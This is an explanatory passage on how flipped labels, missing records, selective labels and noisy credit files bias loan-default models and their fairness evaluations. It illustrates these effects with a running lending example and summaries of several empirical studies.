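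The evidence for any single data set is mostly weak. Six of the eight changes under flipped labels are smaller than their standard deviations, including the one for German Credit, the only loan data. Those standard deviations measure how much individual runs vary, and the average of ten runs is more reliable than a single run, but only the result for marital status is clear. About half of that change was there before anyone flipped a label. A model trained only on married people probably overestimates how many unmarried people have high incomes (see the previous section), which narrows the gap without making the model more accurate.

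The last column raises a further doubt, because the separate and joint experiments disagree there in three of the eight cases. They should agree, since removing the whole group leaves no labels to flip, and the other five cases do match to within 0.01. For German Credit, the difference could easily be noise. For Compas and the X-rays, even the sign changes, and the separate experiments favour leaving the group out. On those figures, including the mislabelled group never produced a smaller gap.

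The most informative result is for women in the Adult data. Including them narrowed the gap by 0.13 with the original labels, but did not narrow it when 20% of the positive labels were flipped.

In the credit score example from the previous section, members of the protected group are 8 percentage points more likely to repay than other people with the same score, and group membership is not an input to the model. The correct approval rate for the group is 50%. Including the group's records in the training data gives the model accurate information about its members but also adds their wrong labels, and a lender might weigh these two effects. If the group supplies half of the records, its effective cutoff is 0.84 / (1 − 0.5 × f).

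| Share of the group's good borrowers marked bad | Group approved if its records are included | Group approved if its records are left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 35% | 30% |
| 9% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 17% | 30% |

Including the group helps it if fewer than about 9% of its good borrowers have a wrong label. Above that rate, collecting more records in the same way lowers the group's approvals. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short account of the same experiments, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues warn that raising a group's share of the data may bring no meaningful gain unless someone also addresses the data's deeper problems.

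That is a reason to spend money on correcting labels before collecting more records, but not a reason to exclude people. Ceccon and colleagues compared only including the whole group with leaving it out entirely, and a small number of carefully checked records might do better than either. Removing 80% of the women from Adult without changing the labels barely changed the gap. A lender that could afford to re-check only a fifth of a group's labels might therefore get most of the benefit of re-checking them all by training on just that fifth.

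### Measuring bias from the records alone

A lender usually has no clean test set, so Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that need only the lender's own records, including each person's group. They call the combination a Data Bias Profile and present it as a prototype.

- Representation difference is the comparison group's share of the records minus the protected group's share. In German Credit it is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.
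- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It is the average of two gaps in how well a model ranks people with good labels above people with bad ones. The within-group gap is the model's AUC for the comparison group minus its AUC for the protected group. The cross-group gap is the chance that a good borrower from the comparison group outranks a bad one from the protected group, minus the chance that a good borrower from the protected group outranks a bad one from the comparison group.
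- Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting group membership, as in the researchers' label-flipping experiments.

Kallus and Zhou (2019) introduced the cross-group gap in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. They used it to examine predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, and found disparities that comparing the model's performance within each group did not reveal.

To test the profile, Ceccon and colleagues injected one fault at a time, now into the test data as well as the training data. Representation difference rose linearly as they removed more of the group. Separation difference rose as they flipped more labels, and proxy strength rose as they added a feature more closely correlated with group membership. Each measure stayed fairly stable when they injected the other faults. On Compas, however, separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels.

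The measures became erratic when almost nobody from the group was left. The researchers could not calculate separation difference or proxy strength with the whole group removed, so they removed at most 95% of it. In German Credit, that leaves about 10 young applicants, of whom only one would be in the test set.

They removed people at random, however, and a lender's missing borrowers may not be typical. The next table applies the first two measures to the running example, with 1,000 people in the comparison group and a model that knows everyone's group:

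| Protected group's records | Representation difference | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0 | 0 |
| 40% missing at random | 0.25 | 0 |
| A tenth of good borrowers marked bad | 0 | 0.18 |
| Half of good borrowers missing | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Complete and correct, but the comparison group's chances run from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Separation difference is higher when good borrowers are missing than when labels are wrong, so a high value does not prove label bias, or even that anything is wrong with the records. The records in the last row have no flaws, and the measure is 0.13 only because 85% of the comparison group repays, compared with 80% of the protected group. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

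A low value does not rule out bias either. If the features reveal nothing about group membership, random flips raise the within-group gap and lower the cross-group gap by equal amounts, so the average stays at zero. Weak proxies may partly explain the Compas result, but they cannot fully explain it, because the measure did respond in Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

A group can also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to labels. Pombal and colleagues simulated this in their bank account data by adding two features that separated fraud from honest applications much better in one invented group than in the other. The groups were the same size and had the same fraud rate. In another experiment, they mislabelled honest applications from one group as fraud. In both cases, one of their main models had lower precision for the affected group, meaning that a smaller share of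 the applications it flagged were really fraudulent. They could not have distinguished the two cases from the lower precision alone.

How much this distorts separation difference depends on how common good labels are. Suppose the lender knows so little about the protected group that everyone in it gets the same score. If 80% of both groups repay and the comparison group's repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, the two gaps almost cancel and separation difference is 0.01. If 20% of both groups repay and the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, it is 0.20, which is more than a flip rate of 0.1 produced in the table above. A lender could avoid some of this confusion by looking at the two gaps separately.

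A simpler weakness of representation difference is that it can be high just because a group is small in the population. A group that makes up a tenth of the population should have a value of 0.8. Ceccon and colleagues suggest judging the figure against the group's share of the people the model will be used on. Even when a group is truly underrepresented, the figure does not show which group a model will be unfair to. When Pombal and colleagues assigned 99% of applicants to one group at random, their models were fair on average, but individual models could be unfair to either group.

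Strong proxies show how precisely a model could direct any label bias at the group, though a model trained on correct labels may use them harmlessly. The researchers recommend using the profile to choose fairness repairs and including it in a data set's documentation. But they give no thresholds for acceptable values on any of the three measures, so for now the profile is useful mainly for comparing data sets. In one comparison, Adult had a high separation difference and strong proxies for marital status, while Folktables had low values of both. Removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced unfairness in Adult but made almost no difference in Folktables.

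### What a doubtful label can prove

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal reasoning to ask when a test on the recorded label is informative about the true outcome. The test is a fairness criterion called sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of good outcomes in both groups.

The definition of an unbiased label depends on whether the label comes before or after the true outcome. A loan officer's note that a borrower repaid comes after the repayment and is caused by it. Such a label is unbiased, in the causal sense, if it does not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Missed payments in the first few months come before a default and can lead to it. A label based on these missed payments is unbiased if people with the same early record go on to default equally often in both groups.

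| Label | What follows in general | What needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the true outcome, unbiased | If the score fails the test on the label, it also fails on the truth | If it passes on the label, it passes on the truth |
| A cause of the true outcome, unbiased | If the score passes the test on the label, it also passes on the truth | If it fails on the label, it fails on the truth |
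| Either kind, biased | Nothing | If the score passes on the label, it fails on the truth |

The further assumptions mostly rule out coincidences and labels too noisy to show a difference. The running example illustrates the last row. After a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers are labeled bad, a model given everyone's group passes the test on the recorded labels, because in each group 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have a good label. But among people with that score, 89% of the protected group actually repay, compared with 80% of the comparison group.

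The researchers checked their reasoning on simulated data, with 10,000 people in each of four causal set-ups. In one set-up, two unbiased labels and one biased label came after the true outcome. A model trained on the biased label passed the test on that label but failed it on the true outcome and on both unbiased labels. The failure was less visible on the noisier unbiased label, so a lender that checks its model against a second, noisy set of records could miss a real problem.

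A second label from a different process, such as another institution's repayment records, is still the most useful thing a lender can have. The method needs at least one unbiased label to identify a biased one, and somebody has to know enough about how the labels arose to tell which is which. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can identify a biased label without that help.

Their analysis also assumes that the people in the records match the people the model will score. If half of the protected group's good borrowers are missing from the records, every remaining label can be correct and meet the causal criterion. But group members with a score of 0.8 would still repay 89% of the time, the same rate as when a tenth of the good borrowers are mislabeled.

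## How real lending records come to contain these biases

Ordinary lending can unintentionally have effects similar to those researchers simulate by flipping labels or deleting rows. A lender observes repayment only from the people it lends to, so its past decisions determine who appears in the data for its next model. The resulting faults are messier than the simulated ones, and some make a group look safer than it is.

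### What a lender never learns

Suppose a lender uses repayment as its label. When it rejects an applicant, it cannot observe whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it has to leave them out of the training data for its next model or guess a label for them. The next model also rejects some applicants, and their outcomes are missing from the data for the model after that.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the problem also makes new systems hard to evaluate, because the evaluation data come from the decision process those systems are supposed to improve.

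Applicants' choices add to the missing data. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, and only 14.7% of the applicants it approved took the loan. They note that lower-risk borrowers often turn down loans or look for better terms. The lender's records may therefore lack many good borrowers it was willing to approve.

### When one group faced a stricter cutoff

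In the running example, suppose loan officers once approved applicants from the comparison group if their chance of repaying was above 0.7, but required a chance above 0.9 for applicants from the protected group. Each group has 1,000 applicants, with chances of repaying spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0.

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan | 750 | 250 |
| Repaid | about 638 | about 238 |
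| Base rate in the records | 85% | 95% |
| Base rate among all applicants | 80% | 80% |

The officers treated the protected group more harshly, yet its records look better because only its safest applicants got loans.

The lender now trains a model on these records and uses its normal cutoff of 0.8. The records include no protected applicants whose chance of repaying is between 0.8 and 0.9, but they include plenty of comparison applicants with the same features. A model that ignores group membership learns from those applicants and approves the right 50% of each group, so it does not reproduce the officers' discrimination.

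A model that treats the groups separately has to extrapolate to protected-group applicants unlike those in the training data. A decision tree gives these applicants the repayment rate of the most similar protected-group borrowers in the data, which is at least 90%. It would therefore approve the whole protected group, including people with a 0.6 chance of repaying.

The distortion disappears if the officers used only information that is in the records and approved some applicants with each kind of file. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) points out that under the first condition, rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same features and group. The second condition gives the model examples of each kind of file to learn from.

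If the officers had also approved a random tenth of the applicants below their cutoffs, both conditions would hold. But the records would contain only about 25 protected borrowers with chances between 0.8 and 0.9. An estimate from 25 records leads to wrongly rejecting applicants with a 0.85 chance about 32% of the time, as shown in the section on under-representation.

The audited lender's approvals probably meet the first condition, because they are fully automated and the lender's data include every feature the model used. Applicants' decisions to accept an offer may not meet it. Kallus and Zhou give the example of applicants who borrow elsewhere, when their chance of doing so depends on their creditworthiness.

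### When loan officers knew more than the file shows

Loan officers often learn things about applicants that are never recorded in the data. Suppose 200 applicants from each group have identical files, and 150 in each group would repay. In an interview, the officers find out who has a secure job. In each group, 100 applicants have secure jobs, and 85 of them would repay. Of the 100 without secure jobs, 65 would repay. The officers approve everyone in the comparison group but only those with secure jobs in the protected group.

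| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan | 200 | 100 |
| Repaid | 150 | 85 |
| Repayment rate in the records | 75% | 85% |
| Next model's decision at a cutoff of 0.8 | Rejects all 200 | Approves all 200 |

The new model favours the group that the officers treated worse. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. It arises in their theoretical model when a prejudiced decision-maker uses information missing from the data and the records contain outcomes only for the people selected. In the omission formula, that group's bad borrowers are more likely to be missing from the records than its good ones, so its odds of repaying look too high.

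If the lender used the officers' decisions instead of repayment as the training label, the model would reproduce the officers' prejudice. It would give protected applicants with this file a score of 0.5 and comparison applicants a score of 1.

Bias reversal can be expensive for the lender. If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it loses 50 by lending to all 200 protected applicants. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares bias reversal with inherited bias for a hiring firm. Bias reversal is better for the firm until past prejudice passes a certain level, after which inherited bias is better. One likely reason is that harsher past selection leaves the chosen people less like the rest of their group, so a model trained on them overestimates the others more.

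### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Credit analysts use reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method assumes that they would all have defaulted. With the officers' cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.9, this wrongly labels as bad about 163 of the comparison group's 800 good borrowers (20%) and about 563 of the protected group's 800 (70%). The records now include everyone, but filling in the missing outcomes this way has introduced label bias.

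The wrong labels all belong to people below the officers' cutoff, so they affect lending differently from random flips. Flipping 70% of the protected group's positive labels at random would lead the lender to reject the whole group. With the officers' labels, a model that uses applicants' group would approve the 25% of the protected group with repayment chances above 0.9, which is exactly the officers' old rule, and the correct 50% of the comparison group. A model without group information would approve only 25% of each group, because half of the good borrowers with chances between 0.8 and 0.9 are wrongly labeled bad.

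Pombal and colleagues imitated this process in their bank account data, where a system may record a blocked application as fraud even though no one confirms it. They relabelled honest applications from one group as fraud until its apparent fraud rate was twice the other group's, and the models then wrongly flagged more of its honest applicants. In the opposite experiment, the group's true fraud rate was twice the other's, and the researchers relabelled its fraud cases as honest until the recorded rates matched. The models' error rates then tended to be equal across groups, which suggests that wrong labels can help a group as well as harm it.

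A better method is to check whether rejected applicants repaid their other debts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used US credit reports to follow people whose mortgage applications had failed. They counted an applicant as defaulting if a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan was at least 90 days overdue within 24 months of the application. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and among approved applicants this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default. The measure is still a substitute for mortgage default itself. Counting every missed card payment would catch more of the people who go on to default on a mortgage, but it would also mislabel many who do not.

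### Why wrongful rejections last longer than wrongful approvals

If a model overestimates some applicants' chances of repaying, the lender makes loans that go bad, and the next model can be trained on those defaults. The lender gets no such evidence when a model underestimates applicants' chances, because it doesn't make the loans.

When a lender learns only from the loans it makes, random errors from a small sample can become a lasting disadvantage, even though they initially go in both directions. Suppose a lender estimates each type of applicant's chance of repaying from past loans and lends only if the estimate is at least 0.8. If a few early records make people with a 0.75 chance of repaying look safe, the lender keeps lending to them, and new defaults eventually correct the estimate. If early records make people with a 0.85 chance look too risky, the lender stops lending to them and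 the estimate never changes. After many rounds, the remaining errors are mostly wrongful rejections.

A lender can break this pattern by making some loans as experiments. In the simulations of *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, a bank starts with one quarter in which it knows every applicant's outcome. After that, it sees repayment only on the loans it makes, and it updates a logistic regression every quarter. The researchers compared five strategies:

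- Lend according to the current model, without experiments.
- Also lend to a random selection of applicants whose scores are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.
- Select from the same uncertain applicants, but favour those with higher predicted chances of repaying.
- Select at random from applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the cutoff.
- Make no experimental loans, but train the model with a formula that also counts the estimated profit from rejected applicants.

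The researchers measured the gaps between groups using the true labels. With moderate historical bias and label bias, the profit formula reduced the gaps far more than the other strategies, which all performed similarly. Without bias, all five produced similar results.

The paper's main text concludes that the profit formula improves fairness at little or no cost. But in the appendix, which covers a much wider range of settings, the formula was consistently the least profitable strategy, and it ranked worst on fairness when the recorded salaries understated the disadvantaged group's true ones. The strategy that favoured higher predicted chances earned the most in nearly every setting, and none of the five strategies was best against every kind of bias.

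The formula may explain the low profits. For a rejected applicant with predicted chance p of repaying, it adds p × g − (1 − p) × L, where g is the gain on a repaid loan and L is the loss on a default. For someone well below the cutoff, a higher p increases this amount whether or not the person would repay. Training therefore raises the scores of rejected applicants without any new evidence about them. That can narrow a gap caused by labels that are too harsh, but it can also lead to bad loans.

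Experimental loans supply missing outcomes, but they probably did little against label bias because the simulation distorts the labels on those loans too. They can also lead to different decisions for two people with the same file, which the researchers warn could break non-discrimination law.

### Unfairness that remains after an adjustment

A lender might try to make up for past discrimination by choosing approval cutoffs that give both groups the same true positive rate. If it calculates those rates only from past borrowers, the adjustment can harm the group it is meant to help.

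Suppose the officers' cutoffs were 0.7 and 0.9, as before, and the model's scores are correct. With a new cutoff of 0.8 for everyone, the lender would approve 71% of the comparison group's past good borrowers and 100% of the protected group's, whose chances of repaying were all above 0.9. The lender would appear to favour the protected group, so it would raise that group's cutoff until the two rates matched.

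| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff after the adjustment | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| True positive rate among past borrowers | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 17% |

Without the adjustment, the lender would have approved 50% of each group. Kallus and Zhou call the cause a disparate benefit of the doubt. The officers accepted less promising applicants from the comparison group, so its past good borrowers include people with fairly low scores. The lender's records lack such borrowers from the protected group, which makes any cutoff look more generous to the protected group than it is.

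Kallus and Zhou tested this on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them from an underprivileged group with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Each applicant's probability of past approval equalled their chance of repaying, and the data included outcomes only for approved applicants. The score ignored group membership and was correct for people with the same features. Kallus and Zhou then chose a separate cutoff for each group to equalise the true positive rates among past borrowers. At every equalised rate from 0.58 to 0.95, the underprivileged group had a lower true positive rate than the other group in the full population. This gap arose because the past lender approved likely repayers more often, which does not require prejudice.

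Which group is harmed depends on how the lender selected people. Kallus and Zhou removed the lowest-income tenth of cardholders from a set of real credit card records, and the adjustment then disadvantaged people under the median age, about 32, over a range of cutoffs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustment disadvantaged older people.

They also found the effect in New York police stops. They took a model that predicts who is carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the police data. When they reweighted the data to match the city's population, the estimated share was still 11% for White people but 14% for Black people and 20% for White Hispanic people.

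The problem does not arise if past approval depended only on group membership. A lender that rejected a random half of the protected group would have fewer records of it, but the good borrowers in those records would still have typical scores. If approval depended on recorded features, the lender can weight each past borrower by 1 divided by the estimated probability that someone with their features was approved. A borrower with a one-in-four chance of approval then counts as four people. In the loan simulation, this correction brought the cutoffs close to those from the full data. It cannot work with the officers' strict cutoff of 0.9, because applicants who failed it never received loans and so have no repayment records to weight.

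### Files that reveal less about some borrowers

Even complete and correct records can be less informative for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson used credit reports for 50 million people to measure how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest.

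The researchers tried to close the gap by improving the model. They trained their own models on up to 219 variables from the credit reports of 364,979 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to minorities. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight made any meaningful difference.

Differences in the content of the files explained much more, accounting for 46% to 53% of the gap in AUC. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files with past defaults were also less informative and more common among minority applicants. Most of the rest of the gap occurred among people with no past default. Minority applicants' first defaults may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable, or lenders may report defaults differently for different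 groups.

This kind of noise arises when the feature columns contain too little information about the people in the data. It differs from both simulated biases because it can occur even when every label is right and no one is missing.

Suppose half of the protected group's files in the running example reveal nothing. The best available score for these applicants is the group's average of 0.8, and it is correct in the sense that 80% of them repay. The effect on approvals depends on the cutoff:

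| Lender's cutoff | Approved if every file is informative | Approved if half of the files reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | 81% |
| 0.85 | 38% | 19% |

Noise pulls scores towards the group's average, so it lowers approvals when the cutoff is above that average and raises them when the cutoff is below it. Label bias that marks good borrowers as bad can only lower approvals.

To estimate the effect on real mortgages, Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of lenders' decisions. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities, and the researchers used this to learn how borrowers near the approval cutoff perform. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. The researchers estimate that if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, the minority approval rate would rise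 by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from lenders rejecting fewer people to whom lending made economic sense.

Approvals for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also reveal more bad risks. Both estimates assume normally distributed noise and exclude any change in interest rates.

Past rejections can also cause this noise. Someone who cannot get a loan adds nothing to their credit file, so their next score is no more precise than the last. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". The problem could persist when the applicant tries another lender, because lenders rely on the same credit reports.

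### The fintech audit

The audit by Coots and colleagues tests whether risk scores are calibrated, as well as how well they rank people. If a score is calibrated, 10% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 10% will default. The researchers' reconstruction of the lender's model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, but was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men.

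Riskier applicants generally pay higher interest rates, so those rates are a check on the lender's own score. Among borrowers with the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The lender's score therefore probably had the same errors.

These errors could explain why the lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers and men. The researchers also considered whether the lender was being cautious and accepting lower returns from safer groups, but its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. Another possibility they considered was that some groups are better at finding cheap offers, but the pattern remained in a simulation in which every approved applicant took the loan they first requested.

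The researchers then estimated what would happen if the lender's model used race and gender, which US law forbids:

| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

The correction for women goes in the direction expected from most simulations, but the correction for Black applicants goes in the opposite direction. The audit cannot show that the lender treats Black applicants generously overall, because it compares the profit on completed loans. A lender that refused a random share of minority applicants and priced the other loans fairly would pass. The calibration test also covers only people who received a loan, and the platform had to infer both race and gender.

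### How the simulated assumptions compare

Many simulations, including the running example, start with equal base rates, but actual repayment rates differ between groups. In the audit, 13.4% of loans to Black borrowers and 10.7% of loans to White borrowers ended in default, as did 11.8% of loans to men and 10.5% of loans to women. Default rates among approved borrowers can mislead, as the officers' cutoffs showed, but Blattner and Nelson also found differences in risk when they included rejected applicants. Equal base rates can still describe a fair world in which past discrimination had not affected people's finances. But a lender that used them to predict repayment today would treat every real difference between groups as an error in its records.

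Random label flips also describe repayment data poorly. When the outcomes of rejected applicants are guessed, the errors fall among people below an old approval cutoff. Other errors may favour the disadvantaged group. Blattner and Nelson cite evidence that lenders more often let borrowers pause payments if they have low incomes or live in areas with more minority residents, which could keep some defaults off the record. Random flips fit better when the label is the decision of a loan officer who ignores merit, but neither study of real lenders examined such labels.

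The mortgage data support the simulated finding that a group's small share of the records matters little by itself, since weighting the groups equally barely changed the gap in AUC. Selective labels also clearly cause outcome-dependent omission in real records. But simulations often remove a group's good borrowers at a higher rate than its bad ones, whereas a lender's rejections remove bad borrowers at a higher rate. Good borrowers who turn down offers are also missing from the records, which has the opposite effect, and the audit does not show which effect is larger.

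The evidence is mixed on whether the same rule fits every group. Blattner and Nelson found that using separate models for each group did not help and that the models used similar variables, which suggests that one rule is enough. Coots and colleagues found that people with the same file repay at different rates depending on race and gender. These results are compatible because AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, not how accurately it predicts their repayment rates. Adding race and gender to the fintech model corrected its calibration errors but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only the AUC would have concluded that group membership made no difference.

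Both AUCs are below 0.71, the AUC of a perfectly trained model in the running example. This supports the earlier suggestion that lenders are closer to the simulations with weak features.

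## Why a biased test set misjudges a credit model

A lender normally checks a new model on records it held back from training. Those records come from the same files as the training data, so they have the same kinds of wrong labels and leave out the same kinds of people. A model that has learned these faults can therefore look better than one that has avoided them.

### Two models, three test sets

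In the running example, a model trained on correct records approves protected applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. A model trained on flawed records approves only those above 0.889, whether a tenth of the group's good borrowers have a bad label or half of them are missing. The table shows the results the lender would get for the protected group by testing each model on correct records and on records with each fault. As before, the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

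| Model and measure | Correct test set | A tenth of good borrowers marked bad | Half of good borrowers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct records: approval rate | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Trained on correct records: true positive rate | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Trained on correct records: false positive rate | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Trained on correct records: profit | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Trained on flawed records: approval rate | 28% | 28% | 24% |
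| Trained on flawed records: true positive rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Trained on flawed records: false positive rate | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Trained on flawed records: profit | 201 | 69 | 69 |

The correct model earns more, 250 against 201, but appears to earn less on either flawed test set, 25 against 69. A lender that chose by measured profit would therefore pick the wrong model.

Wrong labels don't affect the measured approval rate, which is calculated without them, but missing people do. The missing good borrowers were more likely than average to be approved, so the correct model appears to approve only 46% of the group. This looks like a 4-point approval gap, although the model treats both groups alike. Favier and colleagues proved a general version of this for average scores. If a group's good borrowers are more likely to be missing than its bad ones, even perfectly correct scores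 average less on the remaining people than the group's true base rate, unless the features contain no information about repayment.

The reverse is true of error rates. Omission that depends only on the label leaves both rates unchanged, because the good borrowers who remain are typical good borrowers. Wrong labels raise the correct model's measured false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.34, since 45 of the 95 "bad" borrowers it approves are actually good. The comparison group's rate is 0.25, so the model seems to approve too many of the protected group's bad borrowers. Even a perfect model, which approved all 800 good borrowers and nobody else, would appear to approve 29% of the group's bad borrowers.

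The measured true positive rate stays accurate only because the flips are random. If the same number of wrong labels fell on borderline borrowers, those who kept a good label would be stronger than average, and the correct model's measured rate would rise from 0.56 to 0.59. A lender therefore can't tell which of these figures to trust unless it knows which fault its records have.

### Testing the same models on clean and biased data

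Legast and colleagues made this comparison on their student records. They scored every model twice, once on the original version of its test set and once on a version with the injected bias. The comparison covered four data sets, bias strengths from 0 to 0.9, three learning algorithms and eight fairness repairs, along with models that had no repair. They used five measures:

- Accuracy.
- The approval gap, here the difference in predicted pass rates.
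- The equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.
- Consistency, which checks whether similar people get the same prediction.
- The generalized entropy index, which measures how unevenly the predictions benefit individuals. It counts a wrongful pass as a gain and a wrongful fail as a loss.

Under label bias, the approval gap and consistency were the same on both versions of the test set, because neither measure uses the labels. The other three measures changed. The entropy index always showed more unfairness on the clean version than on the biased one.

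Selection bias distorted all five measures, though by less than label bias did at its worst. Self-selection left the stronger men in the test set, so the approval gap looked smaller than it was. Malicious selection made the gap look larger. The equalized odds difference moved less than most of the other measures, which fits the running example. Malicious selection depends only on group and label, so it should not change error rates on average. The changes in the equalized odds difference under malicious selection probably come from the small numbers of people left.

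The ranking of repairs also differed between the biased and clean data. In the science course with label bias, the two repairs that did best on the clean data looked poor on the biased data, in both accuracy and equalized odds. Both switch predictions for people near the cutoff in favour of the protected group, one to equalize pass rates and the other to equalize true positive rates. Three other repairs, including leaving out group membership, looked good on the biased data but had lost a lot of accuracy when measured on the clean data.

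Men are the protected group and a large majority in that course, so the penalty corrupted labels across most of the test set. However, the researchers report the same pattern in their other data sets.

Under malicious selection, the repairs that worked best on clean data appeared to have the least effect when measured on biased data. Reweighing, for example, improved both accuracy and the approval gap on the clean test set, but on the biased set accuracy was lower and fairness did not improve. Two repairs that brought the gap on the biased set close to zero had started to discriminate against the other group.

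Legast and colleagues found no rule reliable enough for a lender to choose the repair that looks worst on biased data. A bad score on such data can come from a model that corrects the data's faults or from a model that is just bad.

### A biased repayment label in simulated lending

In the lending experiment in Baumann's thesis, a bank also uses its faulty labels to adjust the model. The researchers generated 100,000 applicants, half of them women, and trained a random forest on two thirds of them. Men and women were equally creditworthy, but the recorded repayments understated women's creditworthiness by a fixed amount.

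The strongest penalty, 9 points, is severe because the generator's equations imply that true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of only 5 points. Without a penalty, the model classified 86% of applicants correctly and had the same true positive rate (0.82) and false positive rate (0.11) for men and women. As the penalty grew, accuracy against the true outcomes fell steadily and the gaps between the two groups widened.

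After training the model, the researchers tried giving each group its own rule for turning scores into decisions. They chose the rules to equalise a measure such as the true positive rate, the false positive rate, or the share of approved applicants who repay. Calculating any of these measures requires labels, and the bank has only biased ones. The rules therefore equalised the recorded rates but left the true rates unequal. A bank in this position would mistake an unfair, inaccurate model for a fair and accurate one.

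Requiring equal approval rates and leaving gender out of the model both closed the gaps. Neither approach uses the repayment label to compare the groups. Both also had favourable conditions. Salary and city zone were unrelated to gender, so the model had no proxies for gender once it was removed. The penalty was the same for every woman, so it did not change how women ranked against each other, and a separate cutoff for women could undo it. The researchers warn that group cutoffs would work less well if the errors depended on other features. To study this, they built a second version in which the records penalise women who earn less than the median and favour women who earn more.

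Closing the gap in approval rates between groups also doesn't guarantee that it will restore the approvals lost to bias. In the running example, a model with no information about group approved 39% of each group, when the correct figure was 50%.

When Baumann's team instead treated women's lower repayment as real, requiring equal approval rates lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with the difference between the groups. Whether a fairness requirement lowers accuracy thus depends on which outcomes the researcher treats as true.

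### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Much research on fair machine learning assumes that a fairness rule makes a model less accurate. The usual argument is that the rule limits the models a lender may choose from, and the best model from a limited set cannot be more accurate than the best one overall. This argument is sound if the test labels are correct.

In 2019, Wick and colleagues argued that fairer models' loss of accuracy can come from the labels instead. They took records from Compas, the reoffending data set, and treated the recorded outcomes as true. They removed some people so that both groups had the same base rate, then added bias to the labels. They trained a series of models that differed only in how strongly the training pushed the groups' average scores together. The fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the original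 ones.

This is less circular than it may sound, because fairness alone does not produce accuracy. A model that approves applicants at random is perfectly fair by this measure but very inaccurate. According to the decision published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, reviewers liked the ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

Theoretical work from the same year supports this. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that there is always an ideal data distribution on which the fairest model is also the most accurate, even if the same model shows a trade-off on the available data. The proof does not show that this distribution matches any real population. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects on more philosophical grounds that if accuracy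 means agreement with unfair past decisions, the trade-off is only between fairness and unfairness.

Later experiments used real records. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness repairs, includes a set of school records with both a biased and an unbiased label for each pupil. Repairs that achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Legast and colleagues found that several repairs improved both accuracy and fairness on their clean test sets. The approval gap and the equalized odds difference also shrank together on those test sets, although researchers often describe reducing the two as conflicting goals.

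### When the groups really do repay differently

All of this evidence either comes from data in which the groups have equal or nearly equal base rates or rests on the assumption that they should. Legast and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to a fair world of this kind. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites Menon and Williamson's result that a model can reach maximum accuracy and maximum fairness together only if the label is independent of the group.

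Wick and colleagues used the Compas records again but left the difference in base rates between the groups in place. Enforcing fairness now lowered accuracy on the labels they treated as true. The fairer models became more accurate again only when enough label bias had been injected.

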